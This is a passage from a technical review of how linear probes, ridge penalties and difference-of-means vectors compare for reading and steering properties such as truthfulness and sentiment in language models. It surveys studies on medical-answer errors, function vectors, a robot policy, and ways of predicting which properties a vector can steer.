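The AUROC for reading was highest near τ, at 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at τ had 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the difference of means. In LLaMA, it raised the margin by 0.07, compared with 0.33 for the difference of means.

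Raising *λ* can make a direction much better for steering and only slightly worse for classifying. For truthfulness in LLaMA, raising it from τ to 10τ lowers the AUROC by less than 0.01 but increases the steering effect from 21 to 74 percent of the difference of means' effect.

Gemma is the most extreme case. Its difference of means for truthfulness has an AUROC of 0.596, not far above chance, so someone screening directions by AUROC would have discarded it. But steering with it raised the margin by 0.56, almost as much as in Qwen.

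Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model, using six of the directions. Steering worked best with a stronger penalty than reading did in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and property. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the difference of means had no useful effect on the answers. A combination counted if at least one end of the steering range of *λ* was closer to the difference of means than the same end of the reading range, and neither end was further from it. This rule allows the two ranges to overlap, but in 55 combinations they did not.

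The 60 combinations are not independent, because they come from the same three models and two datasets. None of the models has more than about 12 billion parameters. TruthfulQA supplied both the truthfulness directions and the questions for testing them.

The result does not seem to depend on adding the vector. Sadeghi and Becker also rotated the hidden state towards each direction while keeping its length fixed. Rotation reached the side-effect budget in four of the six combinations. In all four, the best penalty for rotation, with *λ* between 3τ and 32τ, was stronger than the best penalty for reading.

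### Predicting the effect from the angle

Sadeghi and Becker's prediction, described earlier, makes the effect of a unit vector proportional to its cosine with δ. At a fixed side effect, the strength that the budget allows matters too:

effect of w(λ) / effect of δ ≈ (strength of w(λ) / strength of δ) × cos(w(λ), δ)

Near the probe end, the cosine is only 0.25 to 0.46, and at the fixed side effect the push can be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along δ. For example, with a cosine of 0.3 and a strength ratio of 1.4, the predicted effect is 0.42 times that of δ.

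The table compares the prediction with the measured effect, both relative to the difference of means.

| Property | Model | λ = τ, predicted / measured | λ = 10τ, predicted / measured | λ = 100τ, predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 1.11 / 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.33 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 1.07 | 0.58 / 1.03 |
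| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.59 / 0.76 | 0.93 / 1.21 | 1.12 / 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.63 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 1.42 | 1.19 / 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.57 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.27 | 0.86 / 1.16 |

The prediction works well for truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, especially from 10τ upwards. It also explains how an intermediate direction can beat the difference of means even if only the push along δ matters. If a modest penalty removes a part of δ that disturbs neutral text, the cosine falls slightly, but the push can be stronger within the same budget.

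For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, the intermediate directions did better than predicted, so the part of the push perpendicular to δ must also have helped. In Gemma, the prediction was too low for both properties. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's δ that is useful for neither reading the properties nor steering them, and that lowers δ's cosine with every other direction. Sampling noise could produce such a component, because the averages of two finite samples can differ a lot by chance along directions with very high variance.

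The correlation between the predicted and measured curves was at least 0.91 in all six cases. A high correlation is fairly easy to get here because both curves start low at the probe end and rise, so the sizes in the table are more informative.

Luo and colleagues found that in Qwen3-14B, a direction's effect was much less proportional to its cosine with the difference of means. They steered the model away from sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user who is wrong, and compared the difference of means with 960 other directions at the same side effect. Some of these were random, some were random combinations of the eight main directions of variation, and the rest were averages of the original paired differences with randomly flipped signs. On average, directions with a cosine of about zero had 29 percent of the effect of the difference of means, those with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73 percent,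 and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85 percent.

Part of this gap may come from step length, because a direction that disturbs neutral text less allows a longer step within the budget. Step length cannot explain the effect at a cosine of zero, where the formula predicts none. Luo and colleagues also used a much larger budget, about 0.1 nats over 16 tokens, so an approximation for small steps may not hold. In both studies, the cosine with δ helps to rank directions, but it is an unreliable guide to the size of the effect.

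### An intermediate direction for sentiment

For truthfulness, no direction on the path clearly beat the difference of means at the main layer, but for sentiment an intermediate direction did. To avoid choosing a winner by luck, Sadeghi and Becker picked the best *λ* on one half of the held-out reviews and measured its effect on the other half. The direction at that *λ* steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the difference of means.

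This gain depended on the texts used to compute the directions and to steer. In the main experiment, the sentiment directions were computed at the last token of an excerpt of up to 120 words, but the steering prompt was the first 24 words of a review plus "Overall, the experience was". In a control, Sadeghi and Becker computed the sentiment directions from the steering prompt, at the token where steering begins. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that appeared only in the steering prompt. The table gives effects relative to the difference of means for both sets of texts.

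| Property | Model | Effect at τ, original texts | Effect at τ, matched texts | Selected direction, original texts | Selected direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
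| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the sentiment gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The sentiment direction at τ also had a much weaker steering effect. In all six combinations, the best penalty for steering was still stronger than the best penalty for reading. The ratio for truthfulness in Gemma is large mainly because the effect of the difference of means fell from 0.56 to 0.19 without the instruction.

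A plausible explanation is that a difference of means taken at the end of a review includes shifts that don't help at the steering position. A modest ridge penalty may remove some of these shifts, and there is less to remove when the texts are matched. The control does not prove this, because it also shortened the sentiment texts, which lowered the best AUROC by 0.014 to 0.025.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) gives independent evidence that the source text matters. The study used the same methods for computing and adding steering vectors, and changed only the texts and token positions that supplied the hidden states. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asks for a behaviour, before any answer, succeeded 48 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for vectors averaged over the tokens of answers that already show the behaviour. These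 rates use the best layers and strength for each condition, so they show potential more than typical performance.

### From answer margins to answers

Steering can raise the true answer's margin without changing the model's choice, because a false answer that was far ahead may still be ahead afterwards. When Luo and colleagues tested their method on 1,024 new factual items, steering raised Qwen3-14B's average margin by 0.37, but they found no reliable change in how often the model chose the correct answer.

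Sadeghi and Becker counted answers in an experiment with 4,000 factual questions from PopQA. They labelled a question "unknown" if none of a model's six answers to it was correct, and steered towards "unknown" to make the model reply "I don't know" more often. The model already declined to answer most of the questions with this label, so the difference of means was largely a direction for declining to answer.

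Steering with the difference of means worked mainly on wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently. The share of these that turned into "I don't know" rose by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. With the probe's direction, it rose by 32, 28 and 18 points, so the probe was clearly weaker only in LLaMA. The gap may have been small because the probes for this property had a *λ* between 3τ and 32τ, which is already some way towards the difference of means.

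Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*. Their method steers a model during mathematical reasoning, using a Fisher discriminant computed within groups of similar reasoning steps. When they replaced the discriminant with the difference of means, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 81.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 74.8 to 72.6 percent on the harder MATH500. It also fell on three other benchmarks.

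In this method, the vector also sets the strength of the push. The push is zero if the hidden state already scores at least as high as the average state on a correct path, and grows as the score falls below that average. Replacing the vector therefore changed both the direction of the push and which states received it. Wang and colleagues did not hold the side effect fixed either, so the discriminant may have helped because it scores hidden states more accurately.

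Sadeghi and Becker separated these two roles in their PopQA experiment. They used the probe to decide which questions to steer and the difference of means to steer them. They compared this with steering every question at a lower strength, where both methods lost the same number of correct answers. Selective steering turned more of the inconsistent wrong answers into "I don't know": 29 percentage points against 25 in LLaMA, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma.

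### Moving directions between models

Two language models have different coordinates, and often different numbers of them, so a direction from model A has no meaning in model B without a translation. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map from A's hidden states to B's on 12,800 neutral texts:

h_B ≈ M h_A + c

They also fitted a separate map from B to A, with a matrix *N*. If A's hidden state shifts by *d*, the translated state shifts by *Md*, because the constant cancels. A steering vector should therefore be multiplied by *M*. A probe in B must recover A's score from B's hidden state. Up to a constant, that score is *w*·(*N* h_B) = (*N*ᵀ*w*)·h_B, so the translated probe is *N*ᵀ*w*, where *N*ᵀ is *N* with its rows and columns exchanged.

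The two rules differ for the same reason that a change of units affects a shift and a probe's weight differently. When the new units make a coordinate's values larger, the shift in that coordinate grows, while the probe's weight on it shrinks.

Sadeghi and Becker tested six ordered pairs of models on both properties. Translated probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Translated differences of means kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect of the target model's own difference of means. The probe's percentage was higher in 11 of the 12 cases.

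Using the wrong translation rule sometimes made vectors and probes much less effective. Gemma's difference of means had 62 to 81 percent of the effect of the target model's own vector when translated into LLaMA and Qwen with the steering rule, but between −13 and 7 percent with the probe rule. Probes translated into Gemma with the steering rule kept at most 17 percent of their above-chance performance.

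The finding that probes transfer better than steering vectors is less certain. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a probe that starts at 0.97 can lose a third of the separation between the classes and still keep about 85 percent of its above-chance score. Translated probes kept 65 to 79 percent of the separation, a larger share than the steering vectors kept of their effect in 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts worse than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect. By the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, 9 of the 12 cases were inconclusive.

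### Choosing lambda for steering

In the main experiment, the best penalty for steering was roughly 10 to 300 times the best penalty for reading. A researcher who chooses *λ* by validation accuracy will therefore tend to choose too weak a penalty for steering. Choosing the strongest penalty within one standard error of the best AUROC is not enough to fix this, because that penalty was at most 3τ and the best steering directions started at 10τ.

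Gao and colleagues acknowledge that higher probe accuracy does not guarantee a reliable steering direction, but they still judge probes mainly by accuracy. Their penalty may not differ from the best steering penalty by the same factor as in Sadeghi and Becker, because they fit logistic regression on standardised coordinates, while Sadeghi and Becker compute their directions from a formula. Sadeghi and Becker's multiples of τ therefore do not carry over directly.

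For ridge regression on class labels, the same multiples of τ carry over, but the penalty you have to enter can be very large. Many programs add the penalty to the total squared error, so *λ* has to be multiplied by the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, a penalty of 100τ means a setting of about 1,000 in LLaMA, where τ is about 0.01, and about 500 million in Gemma, where τ is about 5,000. A search that stops at 1,000 would cover the useful range in LLaMA but fall far short of it in Gemma.

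It is safer to compute the probe's direction at a few penalties, such as 10τ and 100τ, along with the difference of means. The researcher then steers with each direction, setting the strengths so that the side effects are equal, and picks the one that works best on prompts set aside for the comparison. The source texts should match the steering prompts as closely as possible.

Without such a test, the difference of means is a better default than the best probe. Across the 12 comparisons with original and matched texts, it had at least 53 percent of the effect of the direction selected by steering. The direction at τ, near the best AUROC in most cases, had as little as 19 percent of the effect of the difference of means.

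## Studies in which a readable property cannot be steered, or the reverse

Tuning *λ* for steering is worthwhile only if some direction on the ridge path changes the output as intended. For some readable properties, the probe's weights, the difference of means and several other fixed vectors have all failed to do this. One study reports the reverse, a vector that steers well although a decoder cannot find the answer in the hidden states.

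### Wrong answers to medical questions

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 10,178 multiple-choice medical exam questions ten times each, writing out its reasoning. Liu labelled a long wrong answer "overthinking" if the model answered the same question correctly at least six times out of ten. Almost all wrong answers were long enough to qualify, so the label mainly applies to errors on questions the model usually gets right.

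A linear probe on the last token's hidden state distinguished overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.672. This is a weak signal, because always guessing "other" gives 66.7 percent accuracy. A second probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5 percent accuracy.

Liu then tried 29 configurations of fixed-vector steering, most of them on all 1,273 test questions. The table shows some of the results, along with two edits of other kinds.

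| Edit | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Difference of means for the detected type of error | −0.2 |
| The same at three layers | +0.2 |
| The same at five layers | −1.6 |
| Difference of means taken at the end of the question | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Steering based on the correct-versus-overthinking probe | +1.5 |
| The same with a larger strength | −3.8 |
| Direction shared by all types of error | −12.1 |
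| Removing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Small neural network that computes a different edit for each state | +2.8 |

No fixed vector reliably improved accuracy. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, nine configurations changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. There was room for improvement, since taking the majority vote of ten answers raised Llama's accuracy by 7.4 points. The vectors were also strong enough to affect the answers. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38 to 56 percent of the answers and pushed them towards one answer letter.

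A small benefit is still possible, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the first row runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Liu argues that 29 results near zero make a true gain of 2.5 points extremely unlikely, but the configurations use the same questions and many of the same vectors, so they are not independent tests.

The edits only roughly covered both ends of the ridge path. Liu fitted the probes to the 50 principal components with the highest variance. This is a crude form of ridge regression that replaces the gradual factor s/(s + λ) with 1 for those 50 directions and 0 for all others. Liu did not test a series of penalties or hold the side effect fixed.

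### Do the errors share a direction with correct reasoning?

Liu attributes this to overlap between the overthinking direction and directions the model needs for answering. Liu sorted errors into three types (overthinking, wrong facts and faulty logic) and computed the difference of means between correct answers and each type. On average, 88 percent of each vector's squared length lay along the average of the three vectors.

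This figure mostly reflects how similar the three vectors are. If three unit vectors all have cosine *c* with each other, the share of each one's squared length along their average is (1 + 2c)/3. The average cosine was 0.82, which gives 0.88. The three types of error therefore share a direction, but the figure does not show that the model uses this direction to reach correct answers.

The damage from removing the overthinking direction is more relevant. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, whereas removing ten random directions, tested on 300 of the questions, changed it by an average of +0.3 points. However, Liu removed the whole component along the difference of means, which can also delete unrelated variation, and did not test the LEACE edit, which would avoid much of this loss. Random directions are also a weak comparison because activations usually vary much less along them than along a difference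 of means.

Liu also compared overthinking with refusal, which the same code could steer a little. The model refused 4 of 50 borderline requests without steering and at most 9 with it. Only 12 percent of the overthinking vector's squared length lay outside the shared direction, compared with 99.9 percent for refusal, so Liu proposes checking this share before steering. But the shared direction was an average that included the overthinking vector and not the refusal vector. When the average included both, the shares were 34 percent for overthinking and 85 percent for refusal. Two properties are also too few to establish a rule.

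A simpler explanation is that the probe reads the state after the model has finished its answer. A probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy of 62.3 percent at the end of the answer, but only 54.4 percent at the end of the question, before any reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies in the two classes, so chance is 50 percent. The correct letter also differs from question to question, so a fixed vector cannot supply it, as with the arithmetic puzzle described earlier.

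The neural network in the last row avoids part of this problem. Liu trained it to move overthinking states towards the average correct state, with the size and direction of the move depending on the starting state. It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct answers wrong (p = 0.025). This is only modest evidence that a nonlinear edit can help, because repeated runs of the unedited model differed by as much as 3.4 points.

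### Task progress in a robot policy

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, separate three claims that people often make together when a probe works:

- A property is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on new data of the same kind.
- It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right value after someone changes the inputs on which the property depends.
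- It is steerable if moving the representation along the probe's weights makes the model act as it would after a real change in the input.

They tested these claims on π0.5, a model that receives camera images, a robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and outputs movements. The ten simulated tasks included putting a named fruit on a plate. The property was task progress, defined as the share of time remaining in a successful demonstration, so it falls from 1 to 0.

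Progress was weakly decodable, as a probe at layer 0 had an R-squared of 0.95. The test for strong decodability changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, and kept the images the same. A robot that has nearly finished moving the pear has made no progress with the apple, so the probe's reading should return to about 1. The reading hardly changed, which suggests that the probe relied on the images alone.

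They then trained a probe at layer 10 on pairs of original and altered instructions, labelling every altered one as 1. Its reading now stayed near 1 for altered instructions and fell during the task for original ones, but R-squared for the original instructions was only 0.33. This result does not quite meet their definition, because they retrained the probe on the kind of change they were testing, but it does show that the middle layers contain information about whether the instruction fits the task under way. Probes trained in the same way at layers 0 to 4 found almost no such information.

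The steering test used the smallest edit that changes the layer-0 probe's progress reading by the equivalent of a fifth of the demonstration. Separate probes at the 17 later layers showed no change in progress, and the robot's movements did not come close to those from the later stage of the demonstration. The test covered five demonstrations, with one direction, one layer and one strength, and used the probe that had already failed the instruction test. Steering with the layer-10 probe might have given a different result.

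In another of their experiments, on the fruit task, they changed the name of the fruit in the instruction and let the robot act. It still reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. This is more direct evidence that a change of instruction can be readable by a linear probe without affecting the robot's actions. An edit along a direction that carries only the instruction would probably not redirect this policy.

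Both studies found uses for reading a property without steering it. Bhardwaj and colleagues detected episodes with corrupted images by comparing the probe's output with the expected progress, achieving an AUROC of 0.96. When Liu discarded the 40 percent of answers that a correctness probe rated lowest, accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher.

### Steering when the output layer cannot read the answer

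In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors. A function vector is the average hidden state for prompts that contain worked examples of a task, minus the average for prompts without examples. If the examples pair countries with their capitals, adding the vector to the hidden state for a prompt without examples often makes the model give the capital.

Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf decoded hidden states with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state at an earlier layer. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if the correct token was among the top ten for more than 10 percent of prompts at some layer, and a task as steerable if the function vector gave more than 10 percent correct answers.

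| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Readable with the logit lens | 58 | 3 |
| Not readable with the logit lens | 10 | 1 |

The gap for capitals was largest in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached 88 percent accuracy and the logit lens reached at most 5.6 percent.

The logit lens can find information only in the form that the last layer uses, whereas a trained probe can find other forms. Nadaf therefore also trained a small neural network to predict the answer, tested it on unseen words, and compared it with a control trained on shuffled answers. The network could read the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. For example, top-ten accuracy for the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma model was 8 percent with the logit lens, 91 percent with the network and 35 percent with the control.

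Some of the other five cases are ambiguous. Three involve the colours of objects. There are so few common colours that ten guesses cover most of them, and the shuffled control was already right 88 to 99 percent of the time, so the network had little room to beat it by the required 5 points. The remaining two, first letters in one model and synonyms in another, had fewer than 90 words each, so a lack of training data could explain them. Nadaf did not train a linear probe, the decoder most relevant to the ridge path.

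Differences in scoring may also explain some of the gap. For most tasks, steering counted as successful if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, usually five, whereas the logit lens counted as successful only if it gave the answer as the very next token. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's next-token prediction, so it would give the capital there whenever steering made the capital the next token. Yet after steering, it gave the capital for at most 7.8 percent of prompts at any layer in the base Llama model. Perhaps the model wrote another token first, or the answer began with a different token from the one Nadaf was looking for.

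Finally, the vector specifies which task to do, while the decoder tests for a different property, the answer to one particular question. A hidden state can encode the instruction "give the capital" at an early layer, before later layers compute "Paris". This fits Nadaf's finding that function vectors often worked best at early layers, whereas the logit lens could read answers only at late ones. Showing that a property is steerable but unreadable would require failing to detect the task itself. Such a failure seems unlikely here, because the vector is the difference between the average states with and without examples of the task.

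### Several feature vectors for one property

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, offer a different reason why the best vector for prediction may not be the best one for control. They suggest that a network can have several feature vectors for the same property. In their example, a transformer layer adds information about the previous token to the current one:

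t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

Here *tᵢ* is the hidden state at token *i* and *A* is a fixed matrix. Suppose the vector *v* marks toxicity before this layer. After the layer, *v* marks toxicity in the current word and *Av* marks toxicity in the previous word. A probe trained on many tokens may learn *v* + *Av*. A probe trained only on the last word of a prompt, which is often a harmless word such as "the", may learn *Av* alone.

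Both probes may predict toxic text well, but the next word might depend mostly on the current word's toxicity and less on the previous word's. The best steering vector would then be c₁v + c₂Av, where c₁ and c₂ reflect how the later layers use each feature. Wattenberg and Viégas call this account speculative and did not test it.

According to the covariance account, which is based on the difference between filter and pattern, a probe's weight vector can steer poorly because training adjusts it to cancel unrelated variation. If so, steering should improve as the direction gets closer to the difference of means. If there are several feature vectors, the difference of means can also be the wrong direction, because it depends on which features vary with the label in the training texts, not on which ones the model uses.

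A small example shows how the two effects can combine. Let *s* be the toxicity of a text, with variance 1, and let two coordinates carry noisy copies of it:

h₁ = s + e₁
h₂ = s + e₂

Suppose two coordinates each hold a noisy copy of the same signal, with noise variance 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The least-squares probe is proportional to (1, 4) because the second copy is more accurate, while the pattern is (1, 1). If the later layers use only the first copy, a step of length one has an effect of 0.24 along the probe's weights and 0.71 along the pattern. A stronger ridge penalty increases the effect by moving the probe from (1, 4) towards (1, 1), but it never produces the best direction, (1, 0), which has an effect of 1.

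If all the training texts end in a harmless word, the first coordinate does not vary with the label, and the probe, the pattern and every ridge vector point along (0, 1). Steering with any of them has no effect on a model that uses only the first coordinate.

Experiments could distinguish the two accounts. If steering improves greatly as the direction moves from the probe's weight vector towards the difference of means, with the side effect held fixed, this suggests that covariance caused the probe's poor steering. Sadeghi and Becker found such an improvement in most of their comparisons. If the probe and the difference of means point almost the same way and both fail to steer, covariance cannot be the reason.

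If the several-features account is right, vectors taken from different token positions should point in different directions and steer by different amounts, even if they read the property equally well. Ye and colleagues found a large effect of source position, which is consistent with this, although their source texts also differed in other ways. A more direct test would compute vectors at two positions in the same texts, then compare steering with each vector and with mixtures of the two, holding the size of the side effect equal. If the best mixture stayed the same when the training texts changed, it would probably reflect how the later layers use the features. If it changed with the covariance of the training texts, the covariance account would be the better explanation.

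### Agreement and separation as predictors

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict which properties a vector can steer, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Braun steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 with the difference of means from 250 pairs of answers, and measured the change in the model's preference between the two choices on 500 other questions. Depending on the dataset, steering moved the model's preference in the wrong direction on 3 to 50 percent of the questions.

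The first predictor is agreement among the individual difference vectors. For each pair, Braun subtracted the hidden state for the answer without the behaviour from the one for the answer with it, and measured the cosine between this difference and the average difference. If the differences scatter around the average δ with total variance σ², the typical cosine is roughly

‖δ‖ / √(‖δ‖² + σ²)

For example, it is 0.5 when ‖δ‖ = 1 and σ² = 3. A low value means the change varies a lot between questions, so a single vector may be a poor substitute for it.

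The second predictor is how well the two classes separate along the line through their means. Braun measured this by dividing the gap between the classes' mean scores by the standard deviation of scores within the classes. Both predictors had statistically significant rank correlations with the average steering effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. With 36 datasets, a correlation of about 0.33 is enough for significance at the 5 percent level, so a significant predictor can still be weak. All the results come from one model.

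Braun also found that a Fisher discriminant and a logistic probe separated the classes almost completely, even in datasets that were hard to steer. But Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 hidden states used for fitting, and each state had 4,096 coordinates, so the result is not evidence that the behaviours in those datasets were readable.

### Alignment with the output layer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens to predict how well steering works. Billa built 25 concepts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" for a country's continent. The predictor is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct answer first, at the best layer. The steering vector is the difference of means between the two answers, and Billa measured its success by the largest increase in the first answer's probability at any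 layer.

The table gives the rank correlations across all concepts that Billa could test, and then across only those where the logit lens was right more than 10 percent of the time.

| Model | All concepts | Correlation | Concepts above 10 percent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 23 | 0.86 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 | 0.86 | 12 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 0.86 | 10 | 0.93 |
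| Qwen-7B | 23 | 0.90 | 13 | 0.86 |
| Llama-8B | 23 | 0.91 | 14 | 0.84 |

In Pythia and Gemma, much of the correlation between logit lens accuracy and steering success comes from concepts that the lens cannot read and the vector cannot steer. Among the other concepts, lens accuracy was less useful for predicting steering success. In Gemma, the lens was right for 49 percent of prompts about plants and animals, but steering raised the target answer's probability by 0.04. The lens was right for 41 percent of prompts about continents, where steering raised the probability by 0.20.

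The accuracy of a trained linear probe poorly predicted which layer was best to steer. On five sets of tasks in Gemma, such as arithmetic and continuing a sequence, probes were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer. On the sequence task, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

Billa's explanation is that the output step is approximately linear, so adding a vector has roughly the same effect as passing that vector through the output step by itself. This should hold best near the end of the model, where few layers remain to transform the edit. The explanation does not account for Nadaf's function vectors, which steered well when added at early layers. When Nadaf passed function vectors through the output step, even those that steered with more than 90 percent accuracy gave mostly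 unrelated tokens.

Billa's vector has to make one fixed word more likely, whereas a function vector has to make the model carry out a task whose answer depends on the prompt. Output alignment is therefore a reasonable test for steering towards a particular word, but a poor basis for ruling out steering at earlier layers, where Sadeghi and Becker's vectors also worked.

### What a correlation across concepts leaves open

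All these predictors compare one concept with another, so a third factor, such as how well the model knows the subject, could explain both the predictor and the steering result. In Billa's broader tasks, the logit lens was right much more often on prompts that the model answered correctly. Nadaf found correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 between a model's accuracy without steering and the success of function vectors. If knowledge explains both, changing a vector to score better on the predictor may not improve steering.

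Agreement between difference vectors helped to identify which behaviours were steerable, but in Braun's comparison of training prompts, increasing it did not make them more steerable. Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts made the vectors agree much more closely. For some prompt types, vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets. Yet no prompt type steered clearly better than the others. Vectors from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 with each other, but they often succeeded and failed on the same datasets.

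Class separation could be a misleading way to choose a point on the ridge path. The Fisher discriminant maximises the square of Braun's separation score, so a researcher who picked the direction on the path with the highest score would choose the unpenalised probe, which usually steers worse than the difference of means. Concepts with better separation may be easier to steer, but for any one concept, the direction that separates the classes best is often a poor choice. A direction with low separation can still steer a model, as Sadeghi and Becker's difference of means for truthfulness in Gemma showed.
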